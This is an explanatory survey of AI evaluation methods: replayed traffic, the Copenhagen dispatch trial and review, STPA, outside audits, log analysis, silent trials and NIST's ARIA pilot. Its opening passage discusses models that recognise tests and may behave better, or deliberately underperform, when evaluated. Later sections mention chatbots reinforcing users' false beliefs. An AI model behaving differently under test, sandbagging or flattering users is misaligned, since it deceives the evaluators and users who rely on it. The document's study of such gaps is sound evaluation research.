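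Simple arithmetic shows how much uncertainty recognition can create. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, m its rate of misbehaviour in those tests and u its rate in the others. The rate that testers observe is

observed rate = r × m + (1 − r) × u.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests and recognises 80% of them as tests. If it never misbehaves in the tests it recognises, it misbehaves in 5% of the others (1% ÷ 0.2). If recognition makes no difference, it misbehaves in 1% of unrecognised tests. That rate could even be zero if the model misbehaves more in recognised tests, perhaps because it takes the targets to be simulated. It would then misbehave in 1.25% of recognised tests. The same test result is therefore compatible with a misbehaviour rate of anything from 0% to 5% in real use, assuming that unrecognised tests resemble real use in every other way.

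If a model often recognises that it is being tested, a reassuring result is weaker evidence, but this does not show that the model is hiding something. In tests of ability, recognition matters mainly when the model fails, because it might have deliberately underperformed. Monitoring the model in use avoids this problem only if the model cannot learn to recognise monitored conversations.

### Tests built from real traffic

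Supporters of testing before release can reply that these failures mainly discredit artificial tests. Instead of inventing prompts, a developer can take them from production traffic, the requests that real users have already sent to an earlier model. OpenAI has built tests of this kind from ChatGPT conversations. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of past conversations, from users whose privacy settings allow it, and remove names and other identifying details.
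2. Cut each conversation off just before one of the old model's replies.
3. Have the new model write that reply instead.
4. Use another model to check the replies for a particular fault, and have people verify some of its decisions.
5. Treat the share of faulty replies as a forecast of the rate after release.

Real prompts give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. They also include misspellings, missing details and strange requests that a test writer would not think of. Because the prompts are sampled at random, the developer can estimate how often a fault will occur rather than just list examples of it. After release, the developer can measure how often the fault occurs in new traffic and compare that rate with the forecast.

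Suppose a developer replays 50,000 conversations and the checking model marks 40 replies as faulty, a rate of 0.08%. Allowing for chance alone, the 95% range is roughly 0.055% to 0.105%. But if the checking model also wrongly marks one good reply in 2,000, about 25 of the 40 are false alarms, and the true rate is nearer 0.03%. If the developer uses the same checking model after release, it will make the same mistakes, so the forecast could look very accurate even though both figures are far too high. To catch such errors, people have to check some of the replies by hand, both before and after release.

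Replayed traffic has other limits. Only the first new reply is realistic, because the user's next message was a response to the old model, and nobody is there to answer any question the new model asks. An agent that sends emails or edits files needs simulated tools, which may again reveal to the model that it is being tested. Removing personal details can remove the information that made a request dangerous or a reply wrong. A sample of past traffic also misses new uses, and a single replayed reply reveals little about faults that develop over many turns or weeks.

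Epic's second sepsis model, though not a chatbot, offers some evidence of how well this approach can work. Epic validated it on patients from several sites, using a clinical definition of sepsis that outside researchers also used. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, close to what those researchers later found. The comparison also suggests that replayed traffic would predict performance reasonably well for all users together, but much less reliably for a particular hospital or group. A developer could reduce that problem by sampling important groups separately, at least those with enough past traffic.

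### What a fair comparison requires

Several of the gaps between laboratory and field shrink or change direction once both measurements cover the same thing. Epic and the Michigan team had different definitions of sepsis. The two Thai studies described different parts of one screening programme. Before anyone concludes that a laboratory result failed to predict a field result, both should use:

- the same version of the system, with the same settings and threshold;
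- the same definition of success and the same unit, such as patients or individual alerts;
- the same cut-off in time, so that a prediction does not count if staff had already acted;
- every case, including the unreadable photographs and the patients without a blood count;
- ground truth that the system's own output has not influenced.

It also helps to know how people did without the system. An alert that misses 40% of sepsis cases may still be worthwhile if it catches the rest hours before nurses alone would have. The comparison should include what happened to patients, which few of these studies measured well. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI generally neglects the results of treatment in favour of intermediate predictions. They compare this to medical research before the 1990s, when trials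 often measured a substance in the blood instead of whether patients lived longer. Even if laboratory tests perfectly predicted a system's accuracy in use, they might not show whether it would help patients.

Few studies meet these conditions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for evidence on clinical AI after its development. It included only 18 studies or reports, some of which did not involve live use. The direct evidence came mostly from wealthy countries and was skewed towards radiology. The review left out company documents and regulators' databases, so more evidence probably exists than it found.

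Published cases probably also over-represent failures, because a hospital that checks a model and gets the developer's figure has little to publish, whereas a widely used model that misses two thirds of sepsis cases makes the news. Companies have an incentive to publish their own products' successes, but the two biases need not cancel out. Nobody can work out from these cases how often laboratory results fail to predict results in use. To find out, researchers would have to start with every system that a group of hospitals installs in a given year, record each developer's forecast beforehand and publish all the results.

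## How multidisciplinary reviews in context compare with laboratory tests

In autumn 2020, Copenhagen's emergency medical service began using an AI system that listens to calls to 112, the emergency number, and warns the dispatcher of a suspected cardiac arrest. Researchers studied the system on recorded calls, in a randomised trial with working dispatchers, and in an in-context review. The model's accuracy on the recordings almost exactly matched its accuracy in live use, but the trial found no clear benefit for the dispatchers who saw its warnings, a result the reviewers tried to explain.

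### The Copenhagen tool on recorded calls

A person in cardiac arrest is unconscious, so the caller is always a bystander. The bystander can begin chest compressions if the dispatcher recognises the arrest and explains what to do. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) note in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* that each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%. Dispatchers get little practice, because arrests make up only about 1% of calls, or 10 to 20 a year for each dispatcher.

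The system turns the conversation into text and, every second, estimates the probability of cardiac arrest from everything said so far. The estimate rises if the caller says the patient is unconscious, and again if the caller mentions blue lips. When the estimate passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen, but the system never indicates that there is no arrest.

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, started from the finding that dispatchers miss about a quarter of arrests. They ran the model on 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of them about an arrest, and compared its alerts with what the dispatchers had recognised. According to a trade-press summary, *Machine learning to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (2019), the model caught 84.1% of the arrests and the dispatchers 72.5%. The model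 was also faster, with a median of 44 seconds against 54. But only 20.9% of its alerts were correct, compared with 33.0% of the dispatchers' suspicions. In these calls, the model would have found just over 100 more arrests but raised roughly 1,600 more false alarms.

### The trial with dispatchers

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Each time the model flagged a suspected arrest, the software randomly either showed the alert to the dispatcher or hid it. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which a national register confirmed an arrest.

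The model performed about as well in live use as it had on the recordings. It detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and raised no alert in 97.4% of other calls, compared with 97.3% on the recordings. However, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, and 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden. They were about equally likely with or without the alert to start instructing the caller in chest compressions.

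The trial does not rule out a modest benefit from the alert. The published counts give a 95% interval from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The researchers planned the trial to detect an improvement of 10 points, roughly the gap between the model and the dispatchers on the recordings. But only calls that triggered an alert entered the trial, and dispatchers who were not shown the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, the improvement could not have exceeded 9.5 points. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without the alert shown, and they may have learned from the alerts to recognise arrests without them.

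Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had always followed the system, they would have recognised 54 more arrests over 16 months, and the service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of those patients would have survived and who else needed the ambulances, and the trial measured neither. The researchers told the reviewers that a study of patient outcomes would have needed several centres or about eight years.

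The trial also exposed a fault in the servers rather than the model. They were too small for the work, so the system processed only about three quarters of the calls the service received. A test on stored recordings would not have revealed this, because recordings can be queued until the servers are free.

### The Z-Inspection review

The reviewers used Z-Inspection, a procedure Zicari and colleagues had developed for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy where people use it. It has three phases: set up, assess and resolve.

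In the first phase, the organisers check possible members for conflicts of interest, choose a team and agree on the boundaries of the review. The Copenhagen assessment involved about 30 people, including philosophers, lawyers, social scientists, engineers, cardiologists and other clinicians, and patient representatives. The team excluded the company that built the system because the company had a commercial interest. The team also signed no confidentiality agreement with the company, so it could not examine the model's internal workings.

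Assessment begins with scenarios of use. The team held workshops with the researchers who had commissioned the tool, and described what happens during a call, who is involved and what each person wants. An ambulance crew wants correct information before it arrives. A family wants to know that everyone did everything possible, and may look for someone to blame if the patient dies. The company wants satisfied customers and a profit.

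This work revealed design decisions that did not show up in the accuracy figures. An earlier version of the tool had analysed background noise, including the gasping that often follows a cardiac arrest. But passing buses and scraping chairs made similar sounds and caused many false alarms. The designers therefore made the model ignore everything except words, even though gasping is a strong sign of cardiac arrest.

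Team members then wrote down possible problems in their own words. They worked in four separate groups (ethics, law and health care, health care alone, and machine learning) so that one view could not sway everyone. Each group matched the problems it had listed to the four principles and seven requirements in the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI. In a final workshop, the team merged the results into ten issues and nine tensions.

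A tension is a conflict between things that people value, such as a dispatcher's freedom to decide and the accuracy of the decision. The team sorted tensions into three kinds:

- a true dilemma, which any AI system for the same problem would face;
- a dilemma in practice, which comes from the features of this particular system;
- a false dilemma, which a known technical procedure would remove.

The team classed eight of the nine conflicts as true dilemmas and one as a dilemma in practice. At least one of these labels is doubtful. The team called the conflict between fairness and accuracy a true dilemma because biased training data might lead the tool to fail some minorities. But it also recommended training the model on a more representative set of callers, which could make the tool both fairer and more accurate.

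In the resolve phase, the team makes recommendations about such conflicts, but the people responsible for the system have to settle them. The team may return later to check on the system. For instance, the team pointed out that more patients might survive if dispatchers had to follow every alert, but that dispatchers would then lose control of a decision for which they remain answerable. The emergency service had to decide whether to make following the alerts mandatory.

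### What the reviewers found, and what they assumed

Nobody had clearly defined whether the alert was advice or an instruction, and accounts of the trial differ on what dispatchers were supposed to do. Blomberg and colleagues write that a dispatcher who accepted the alert was to send an ambulance and a physician at once, while Zicari and colleagues write that dispatchers were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. These instructions could produce quite different delays.

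The review raised several other problems that the recordings and the trial had not reported:

- The tool missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish, had a heavy dialect or were not beside the patient.
- Ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers what they found, so a dispatcher who ignored a correct alert might never learn of the mistake.
- Callers did not know that an AI system was listening.
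- The tool had no CE mark, the European safety marking for medical devices, although the team thought it very likely that the tool was one.

Some of this could have been found without a review in context. A laboratory test could have compared callers by language if someone had thought to label the recordings, and a lawyer could have asked about the CE mark by telephone. The team brought together people who thought to ask these questions. Its information about language came from a workshop, and it published no error rate for each group, so a laboratory test would still be the better way to measure the gap.

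The reviewers were less successful at explaining the trial's result. They suggested that dispatchers might distrust the alerts, tire of them because fewer than one in five was correct, or fear that the tool would expose their mistakes. They also wondered whether the alert was too easy to overlook. These were hypotheses, but in a later recommendation the reviewers wrote that the trial "showed an important lack of trust". The trial measured recognition and timing, not trust. Dispatchers who trusted the tool completely could have produced much the same result if they usually recognised the arrest themselves soon after the alert appeared.

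The 2021 paper was preliminary, and the team had not yet checked the claims it had collected. The review was also not fully independent. Zicari and colleagues call it a self-assessment by independent experts together with the main stakeholder, and two of the researchers who ran the trial co-wrote the paper. The team confirmed the trial's main findings from an anonymised set of its data, but it already knew the result, so it did not predict them.

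### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The missing feedback from ambulance crews came up in Copenhagen through discussion. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), includes a step for finding such gaps. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapt STPA to AI and try it on three systems: a sepsis alert for premature babies in the Netherlands, an automatic insulin controller, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

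The analyst first lists losses, meaning things people value and could lose, and the hazards that could lead to them. For AI, Rismani and colleagues include losses such as privacy and creativity as well as death and injury. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the work and what feedback they receive. To find unsafe control actions, the analyst asks whether each decision or command could lead to harm if it is issued, omitted or issued at the wrong time. Finally, the analyst looks for causes, such as missing feedback, a faulty component or a user's mistaken idea of how the system works, and writes a safety requirement for each cause.

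In the fragment below, the loss and the hazard come from the analysis of the Dutch alert. The remaining entries are a simplified illustration.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A premature baby dies or suffers an injury |
| Hazard | The clinician misdiagnoses the baby |
| Control structure | The clinician orders blood tests, guided by the alert and the baby's condition |
| Unsafe control action | The clinician orders no test when the baby has an infection and the alert is silent |
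| Cause | The clinician believes that a silent alert rules out sepsis |
| Requirement | Staff order a test when they see signs of infection, whatever the alert shows |

To draw the diagram, the analyst must decide who controls whom. Clinicians go above the alert if they may ignore it, and below it if the hospital obliges them to follow it. An analyst diagramming the Copenhagen call centre would have had to answer the same question about dispatchers, perhaps before the trial began.

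STPA also links each cause to someone who can act on it. In the fragment, the person in charge of training could correct the mistaken belief, and the ward's managers could enforce the requirement. An accuracy test that recorded only a missed case would give them little information about what to fix.

But an analyst can do all of this at a desk. For the Dutch alert, which was still under development, the information came mainly from a preliminary meeting with the developers and a published paper. Such an analysis can show that a clinician might misread the absence of an alert, but finding out whether any clinician does requires asking or observing the staff. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's values also affect which losses appear on the list. Four graduate students tried an early draft of their guideline. This trial helped make the guideline clearer but could not show how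 many real hazards the method finds.

### The medical algorithmic audit and local approval

The medical algorithmic audit, which Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, stays closer to laboratory testing. Its stages would apply to the emergency-call tool roughly as follows:

1. Scope: state what the tool is for, who will use it and what harm a missed arrest or false alarm could cause.
2. Mapping: trace the path from the caller's voice to the ambulance and list where errors could enter, for instance with failure mode and effects analysis, which considers how each part could fail.
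3. Testing: look for patterns in the errors, and compare groups such as native and non-native speakers.
4. Reflection: decide with clinicians which risks are acceptable and what has to change.
5. Follow-up: check that the changes worked and that no new errors have appeared.

The testing stage could measure the language-related difference that the Copenhagen workshop reported. It would help less in deciding whether dispatchers should obey the alert, because recordings don't contain the answer.

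A hospital or ambulance service also needs some way to decide whether to install a system at all. In Copenhagen, the Danish Patient Safety Authority approved the trial, the regional research ethics committee waived the requirement for ethical approval, and the head of the emergency service permitted routine use. Zicari and colleagues nevertheless found it unclear whether the authorities and committees had assessed the tool's safety sufficiently. The service put the tool into use after the trial had ended but before the results were published. If each body examines a different matter, a system can receive several approvals without a proper safety review.

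Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) suggest better questions for local decisions about AI in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*. They imagine a company offering a hospital an AI system that alerts staff when patients deteriorate. The product has high accuracy, regulatory approval, customers in other hospitals and a first-year discount. Habli and colleagues suggest the hospital should ask how the AI could improve people's work, whether it would be safe to use there, and how staff and AI could make decisions safely together.

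For the imagined alert, this means finding out where the delay occurs. Hospitals often already identify deteriorating patients but don't step up their treatment, and in those cases a more accurate alert adds little. For emergency calls, Habli and colleagues would begin with what dispatchers find difficult, such as slurred speech or a poor telephone line. A tool that made callers easier to understand might help more than one that repeats the dispatcher's judgement. This is still a design idea and would need its own trial.

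### Reviews and laboratory tests side by side

In the table below, the laboratory column covers tests on a fixed set of cases, and the other column mainly covers reviews like the one in Copenhagen. STPA has features of both, since an analyst can easily repeat it at a desk but still has to make many judgements.

| | Laboratory test | Review in context |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards it can find | Wrong outputs, slow outputs, and differences between groups that testers have labelled | Unclear authority, missing feedback, legal gaps and questions that nobody has tested |
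| Repeatability | High while the data and the system stay the same | Lower, because the team, the staff and the workplace change |
| Agreement between assessors | High on the score, less so on what to score | Unknown for Copenhagen, where the groups published only a merged list |
| Cost and time | High for collecting and labelling cases, low for each repeat | High each time: three days from each of 30 people would come to 90 working days |
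| Dependence on the host's goodwill | Low if the testers have the model and the data | High, because the host supplies the staff, the records and the account of events |
| Power to stop use | Only if a developer or regulator makes a pass compulsory | Only if the host or a regulator agrees to act on the findings |

Organisations that volunteer for a review are probably not typical, since one with something to hide is unlikely to invite 30 experts to examine its system. Participation in Z-Inspection is voluntary. Zicari and colleagues think this makes organisations open to its recommendations, though they cannot guarantee that anyone will follow them. Laboratory testers have a similar problem when a company owns the model, but once they have a copy, they no longer depend on what the company's staff choose to tell them.

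### The objection that reviews are subjective

Critics can object that a review depends on who takes part. Another team might have put ambulance costs first and hardly mentioned dispatchers' autonomy. Members choose which facts count as problems, and they may settle on an explanation because everyone finds it plausible, as the remark about trust suggests. The paper also says both that dispatchers helped design the alert and that they were not involved in the system design. Both may be true if the second statement refers only to the model, but the paper does not make this clear.

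Defenders of reviews can argue that separate groups, written reasons and a common list of principles make it harder for one person to dominate and let outsiders see how the team reached its conclusions. Laboratory tests also involve judgement. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about when sepsis began, and their AUROCs differed greatly as a result. The Copenhagen tool's designers decided how many false alarms to accept for each additional cardiac arrest detected, and the reviewers could find no justification for the designers' choice.

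Zicari and colleagues add that a review can examine whether the tool addresses the right problem. A laboratory test can show that the tool detects cardiac arrests more often than dispatchers do, but someone still has to ask whether dispatchers needed help detecting them.

This reply works better for some findings than for others. A second team can check whether a tool has a CE mark or whether crews report back to dispatchers, but two careful teams could reasonably disagree about whether autonomy should yield to accuracy. Explanations such as distrust fall in between, because researchers can test them by interviewing dispatchers or changing the alert. A review would be easier to trust if it kept these kinds of finding apart and published the groups' separate lists before merging them. Readers could then see which problems all four groups had noticed and which had come from only one.

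### What a direct comparison would involve

There is little evidence that multidisciplinary reviews in context prevent harm. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how an AI system works together with its surroundings or with other systems. Of the 58 documents they kept, 38 proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one, and about a third were on health care, the most common field. They contrast AI auditing with aviation, where audits require outside auditors, a traceable process, and whole-system tests for faults that arise at that level.

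The Copenhagen studies do not directly compare the two methods either, because they were done one after another and the reviewers knew the earlier results. A fair study could take 20 AI systems that hospitals are about to install. For each system, two review teams and two laboratory teams would work separately with equal budgets, and each team would list the hazards it found before use began. Other investigators, who did not know which team had listed which hazard, would then check whether each hazard was real.

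Without waiting for a patient to be harmed, the investigators could check whether a tool misses more cardiac arrests among non-native speakers, or whether staff take the absence of an alert as proof that a patient is well. Teams would have to report any serious danger at once, but the study could still record who had found it. The investigators would also look for hazards that no team had listed, and clinicians would grade the severity of each hazard so that a long list of trivial problems would not outrank a short list of grave ones.

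Having two teams of each kind would show how well assessors agree and allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one review team names 20 real hazards and the other 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it was equally likely to find any hazard, its 15 are about half of the total, so there are about 30. The two teams found 25 different hazards, so both missed about 5. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate is too low when some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see, so the real number missed would probably be higher.

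## Methods for gathering evidence in the field

An auditor checking whether a suspected hazard is real needs evidence from where the system is used, and the kind of evidence they can gather depends largely on their access. Anyone with an ordinary account can send a chatbot questions and record its answers. A hospital's analysts can also look up what happened to each patient afterwards.

### Audits from outside

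In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed a way to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In the version best known today, researchers send employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, such as Emily or Lakisha, and count the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing online platforms in a similar way.

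Their opening example is SABRE, a flight-booking system owned by American Airlines. It often listed an American flight first, even when other airlines had shorter and cheaper ones. The company's president told Congress that this advantage was the reason for having built the system. One odd search result could have many causes, so Sandvig and colleagues wanted audits that repeat a test often enough to reveal a pattern. They described five designs:

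| Design | What the auditor does | Access needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program | The company's code | Misses harm that arises only when the code meets particular data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they did and saw | Willing users | Faulty memories, and users who differ in many ways at once |
| Scraping audit | Sends many automated requests and stores the replies | Public pages or a programming interface | Requests that no real user would make |
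| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | Accounts on the platform | Invented users who don't behave like real ones |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to carry out set tasks | People with accounts | Tasks that differ from what people would do unprompted |

Reading code is less useful than it sounds. After the discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what one part of it did, and eventually fed data into it to find out. Reading code is even less useful for a language model, because its behaviour depends mostly on billions of weights that nobody can read like instructions.

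Scraping is good for making an inventory of what a system can offer. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix pages one after another and found 76,897 micro-genres of film, including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". The list did not show which genres the recommendation system presented to each customer.

Auditors can use simulated users to study hazards that depend on who the user appears to be. Shortly before Germany's election in February 2025, the campaign group Global Witness opened new accounts on several social media platforms, followed the main parties equally and recorded what the platforms recommended. On TikTok and X, the recommended political posts from accounts the group had not followed leaned towards the far-right AfD. But a handful of new accounts with no friends or history may get recommendations that few real voters would see.

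Sandvig and colleagues considered recruiting users the most promising design. Aniko Hannak and colleagues used it in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). They recruited people through a crowdsourcing site to search online shops, and sent the same searches at the same moment from a browser with no history. Without this control, they could have mistaken an ordinary price change for personalization. Several shops showed some customers different prices or a different order of products.

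Outside auditors can test a chatbot quickly and cheaply by sending questions through its programming interface. However, the public product may add its own instructions, filters and memory of earlier conversations, so the findings could be accurate for the system tested but not for the one customers use.

### Donated data

In a data donation, people give researchers a copy of what a system showed them, so the evidence doesn't depend on memory. The researchers recruit donors, help them export their records or install a browser extension, remove personal details and label the material. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, considers this data more realistic than data from simulated users. The results are also harder for an audited company to dismiss.

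In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues studied chat logs donated by a small group of people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers could follow long conversations in which the chatbot kept agreeing with a user's false beliefs, a pattern that a test with single questions would miss.

Donated conversation logs are suited to studying hazards that build up over weeks of private use. Their main weakness is that donors are self-selected. From the logs of people who report harm, researchers can learn how a conversation went wrong, but not how often this happens. People in the worst condition may be unable or unwilling to donate, and even a large appeal for volunteers would miss most users who don't care about the subject.

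### Records from inside an organisation

Many US health systems have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complicated illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited the algorithm at a large academic hospital. For each patient, they had the algorithm's score, the insurance claims used to calculate it and medical records from the following year. They compared Black and white patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker.

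The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. At a given score, Black and white patients had similar costs. But the programmes were meant for people who needed care, and US health systems spend less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients have poorer access to care.

To see how the error arises, suppose two patients both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $10,000 a year. The other works shifts far from the nearest clinic, and their care costs $6,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it excludes the second patient even when its cost predictions are perfect.

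The algorithm would therefore have passed a test of how accurately it predicted costs. Outsiders could not have found the fault by testing it with made-up patients either, because they have no later health outcomes to compare with their scores. After the audit, the maker confirmed the result in its own national data. It also worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined health with cost, which greatly reduced the gap.

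This method suits hazards in which a system predicts a convenient substitute for what people want it to predict. It requires linking the system's output to the later outcome for the same person, which usually only the organisation using the system can do. The method typically errs because the records share some of the system's gaps. For example, a patient who never sees a doctor has few recorded illnesses as well as low costs, so the real difference in need may be larger than the audit can measure.

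### Conversation logs

For a chatbot, the corresponding records are conversations, which are numerous and often private. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, lets analysts look for patterns without reading them. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out personal details.
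2. Software groups the answers by similarity of meaning.
3. A model writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. The system removes groups with too few users or conversations, because an unusual topic could identify someone, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, for analysts to browse.

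To validate Clio, Anthropic ran it on artificial conversations whose topics were known, and it recovered the mix of topics well. This is useful evidence, though model-written conversations are probably tidier than real ones. Anthropic also used Clio to find harmless requests that its safety filters had wrongly flagged, and groups of accounts that were coordinating to produce spam. Repetition across conversations revealed the spam, so no single conversation had to look suspicious.

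Log analysis suits hazards that leave a trace in the text across many users. Its typical error is missing rare cases, because it removes small groups to protect privacy. If only three people ask about a dangerous substance, their group is removed, so an auditor looking for rare, serious cases has to search for them separately. The results also depend on the set questions used to group conversations. If those questions cover only the topic, a flattering reply about a business plan is grouped with other business plans, and the analysis misses the flattery.

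In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used a similar privacy-preserving approach to look directly for potential harm in Claude conversations. They searched for interactions that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases were a very small share of the total, but even a small share of a popular chatbot's traffic involves many people. Users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others, which fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o. The researchers could report only potential harm because the logs don't record what users did after the conversations.

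### Silent trials and staged introduction

Other methods need the cooperation of the organisation that is about to use a system. One is the silent trial, in which staff compare the system's hidden predictions on live data with the real outcomes. Since nobody acts on the predictions, they cannot influence the outcomes. Such influence complicates most audits of systems already in use.

Jethro Kwong and colleagues ran a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto (*The silent trial*, 2022). Their model used ultrasound images to predict which children with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. It did far worse on new patients than it had in development, and the team traced the drop to changes in the patients and the images. The hospital could fix the problem before any child's treatment depended on the model.

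A silent trial works well for detecting distribution shift and technical faults such as missing data or overloaded servers, but a good result can be out of date by launch if the trial ended months earlier.

Staged introduction also shows what people do with the system's output, which a silent trial cannot. The organisation switches the system on for some wards, clinics or customers before others, preferably in random order, and compares the two groups over the same period. Randomising whole wards or clinics, rather than single calls as in Copenhagen, makes staff less likely to apply what they learn from the system to cases handled without it, but leaves far fewer units to compare.

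Starting centres on AI at different, randomly chosen times would also have helped the Polish colonoscopy study. Budzyń and colleagues could then have compared centres using AI with centres still waiting for it, and a national change in the number of patients would have affected both groups.

### Observation and interviews

The numbers from a trial seldom show what caused them, so auditors also watch people work. They follow a task from start to finish, note where staff depart from the official procedure, ask about it soon afterwards and repeat this at other sites. Beede and colleagues did this at the Thai eye clinics, where nurses could show them why the system was rejecting photographs. They needed permission to be there and some of the nurses' time, but not access to the model.

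Observation is the best way to find a poor fit between a system and a workplace, but two errors are common. Staff may follow the rules more closely while someone is watching, and they may give a plausible explanation that is wrong. Auditors should therefore check explanations from interviews against logs or a trial, which nobody had done for the supposed distrust in Copenhagen.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

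NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) compares three kinds of evidence on the same systems. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes model testing to confirm what an application can do, red-teaming to stress-test it, and field testing to see how people use it. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025).

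The applications had to handle one or more of three everyday tasks, each a harmless stand-in for something more serious:

- An application that discusses a television series without giving away the plot has to withhold certain information, as it would with private or dangerous material.
- A meal planner has to respect a person's diet, which stands in for harms from personalisation.
- A travel planner may confidently state falsehoods, and red-teamers could try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

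The full report (NIST, 2025), published in November, includes the test instructions. The model test of the meal planner used a script of eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy. Red-teamers tried to make each application either reveal forbidden content or withhold permitted content. Field testers had an ordinary goal, such as planning a trip, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Seven trained annotators labelled 508 conversations across the pilot.

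*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three of the applications, based on ratings from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers and annotations of 196 sessions. Each answer was converted to a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk that the application is invalid or unreliable. These numbers were combined within each question, then across questions, then across annotators and testers, to give one score for each of the three kinds of testing. An application's overall score is the highest of these three scores.

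| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The scores can't be used to rank the applications, because the tasks differ and the pilot didn't measure uncertainty. Comparing scores within a row is more informative. Each application got its worst score from a different kind of testing, so an evaluator who used only one kind would have missed the worst score for two of the three applications.

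The meal planner has the widest gap, and Greenberg and colleagues give three possible reasons. Users may have overlooked faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle scripted single questions badly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. No one can tell from the pilot which of these reasons is correct. The overall score is the worst of the three results, so the 6.30 comes entirely from the short script. Averaging them would have given 4.16.

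The television results suggest that testers' opinions need checking. Field testers' answers about whether the application had revealed spoilers produced a score of 0, the lowest possible risk, but annotators who read the field-test conversations gave guardrail violations a score of 3.26. The difference may partly reflect that annotators also counted permitted information that the application withheld. Someone who has never watched a series may also not recognise a spoiler. Annotators had trouble too, and in an initial round they could not decide in 111 of 741 judgements whether an application had broken its rules.

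The pilot is closer to a controlled study with users than to a field audit. NIST describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions", and participants did not depend on the answers for real meals or holidays. The pilot's main contribution is a way to present different evidence about one system together while keeping each part visible.

The Decoder reported in *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems at a two-day red-teaming event under the ARIA programme in October 2024. The results had not been published when the article appeared.

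### Incident databases

An incident database can be compiled without access to the AI systems it covers. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, depends largely on published reports. Someone submits a link, usually to a news article, and editors check that it describes harm or near-harm involving an AI system. They then add the article to an existing incident or open a new one. For example, the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 is one incident with many articles attached. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds articles automatically, which is faster but also depends on news coverage.

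A harm enters the database only if someone notices it, learns that AI was involved and interests a journalist. If each step lets through one harm in ten, the database contains one in a thousand. A fatal crash nearly always gets through all three steps, but when a faulty filter rejects a job applicant, usually no one notices.

The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much harm AI causes. It can rise because newspapers become more interested in AI, and it will be low for countries whose press the editors cannot read. Manufacturers of medical devices must report certain events to regulators, which reduces this dependence on the press. The databases are still useful for showing that a kind of failure is possible.

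### How often audits cover deployment

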